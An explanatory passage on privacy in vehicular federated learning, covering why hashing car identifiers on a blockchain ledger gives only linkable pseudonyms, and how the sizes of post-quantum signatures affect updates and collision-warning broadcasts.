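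### Why hashing an identifier doesn't make a car anonymous

*FAPL-DM-BC* (Narkedimilli, Sriram and colleagues, 2025) logs each vehicle's update on a private blockchain under a unique hash, a short fingerprint of the data. It uses the hashes to make updates traceable, which works against anonymity, even though a ledger that lists hashes instead of names can look anonymous.

The hash of an update changes every round, so it doesn't by itself link a car's updates. But anyone who has a copy of an update can recalculate the hash and find the entry. To keep a reputation, the ledger would also need a value that stays the same for each car. A hash of the car's number plate or identification number would serve, but it has two weaknesses:

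- The same number always gives the same hash. The hash is therefore a permanent pseudonym, and anyone who can read the ledger can link all the entries under it.
- An attacker can hash every possible number and compare the results. Three letters followed by three digits allow about 17.6 million number plates, which a computer that calculates a million hashes a second would get through in 18 seconds.

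Mixing a secret random number into the hash prevents the guessing, but a car's entries remain linkable if it uses the same number every time. If it uses a new number each time, nobody can add up its scores unless someone keeps a list of which hashes belong to which car. Whoever keeps that list can trace every car, as the authority in CPPA-SM2 can.

### Moving to post-quantum signatures

A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures that vehicle credentials use today. A typical elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, while its quantum-resistant replacements are 666 bytes for Falcon-512, 2,420 for ML-DSA-44 and 17,088 for the fast version of SLH-DSA at its lowest security level. Public keys grow from about 33 bytes to 897 for Falcon-512 and 1,312 for ML-DSA-44, but an SLH-DSA key is only 32 bytes.

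The size of the signature hardly matters for a large model, since an ML-DSA-44 signature adds about a thousandth of a percent to a 230-megabyte upload. It matters more for small or heavily compressed updates. Salehi and colleagues reduced each parameter from 32 bits to one, which should shrink an update by about 97%. With post-quantum signatures, the total upload shrank by 92.4%, presumably because the signature stayed the same size. With the shorter messages, the server still received and verified more updates per round, an average of 26.5 instead of 19.6.

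Signature size matters most for the collision-warning messages that cars broadcast about ten times a second. If each message carried an ML-DSA-44 signature, and the car also sent its certificate (a public key and the authority's signature) once a second, each car would transmit about 28 kilobytes of security data a second. A hundred cars within range would need 22 megabits per second, but one common vehicle radio standard usually runs at 6. With elliptic-curve signatures and keys, the same cars would need about 0.6. If manufacturers responded by changing pseudonyms less often, drivers would lose some privacy.

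The designs also differ in what an attacker who records messages today could learn from them with a future quantum computer. In CPPA-SM2, the attacker could calculate $c$ from $cG$ and unmask every stored pseudonym. *A Conditional Privacy-Preserving Identity-Authentication Scheme for Federated Learning* acknowledges that quantum computers would make its signatures insecure and suggests replacing them with lattice-based cryptography.

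The anonymous credentials of Sadiah and Nakanishi would better protect anonymity against an attacker with a quantum computer. Such an attacker could forge certificates and reputations, because their security rests on a problem that quantum computers could solve. But the commitments hide their contents from an attacker with any amount of computing power, so old recordings should stay anonymous.

A post-quantum version would need a new proof system with larger proofs. That should be practical for a car that makes one proof per interval, since even a 100-kilobyte proof would take only 0.2 seconds to send at 4 megabits per second. With five-minute intervals, a car driven for an hour a day would send 1.2 megabytes of proofs daily.
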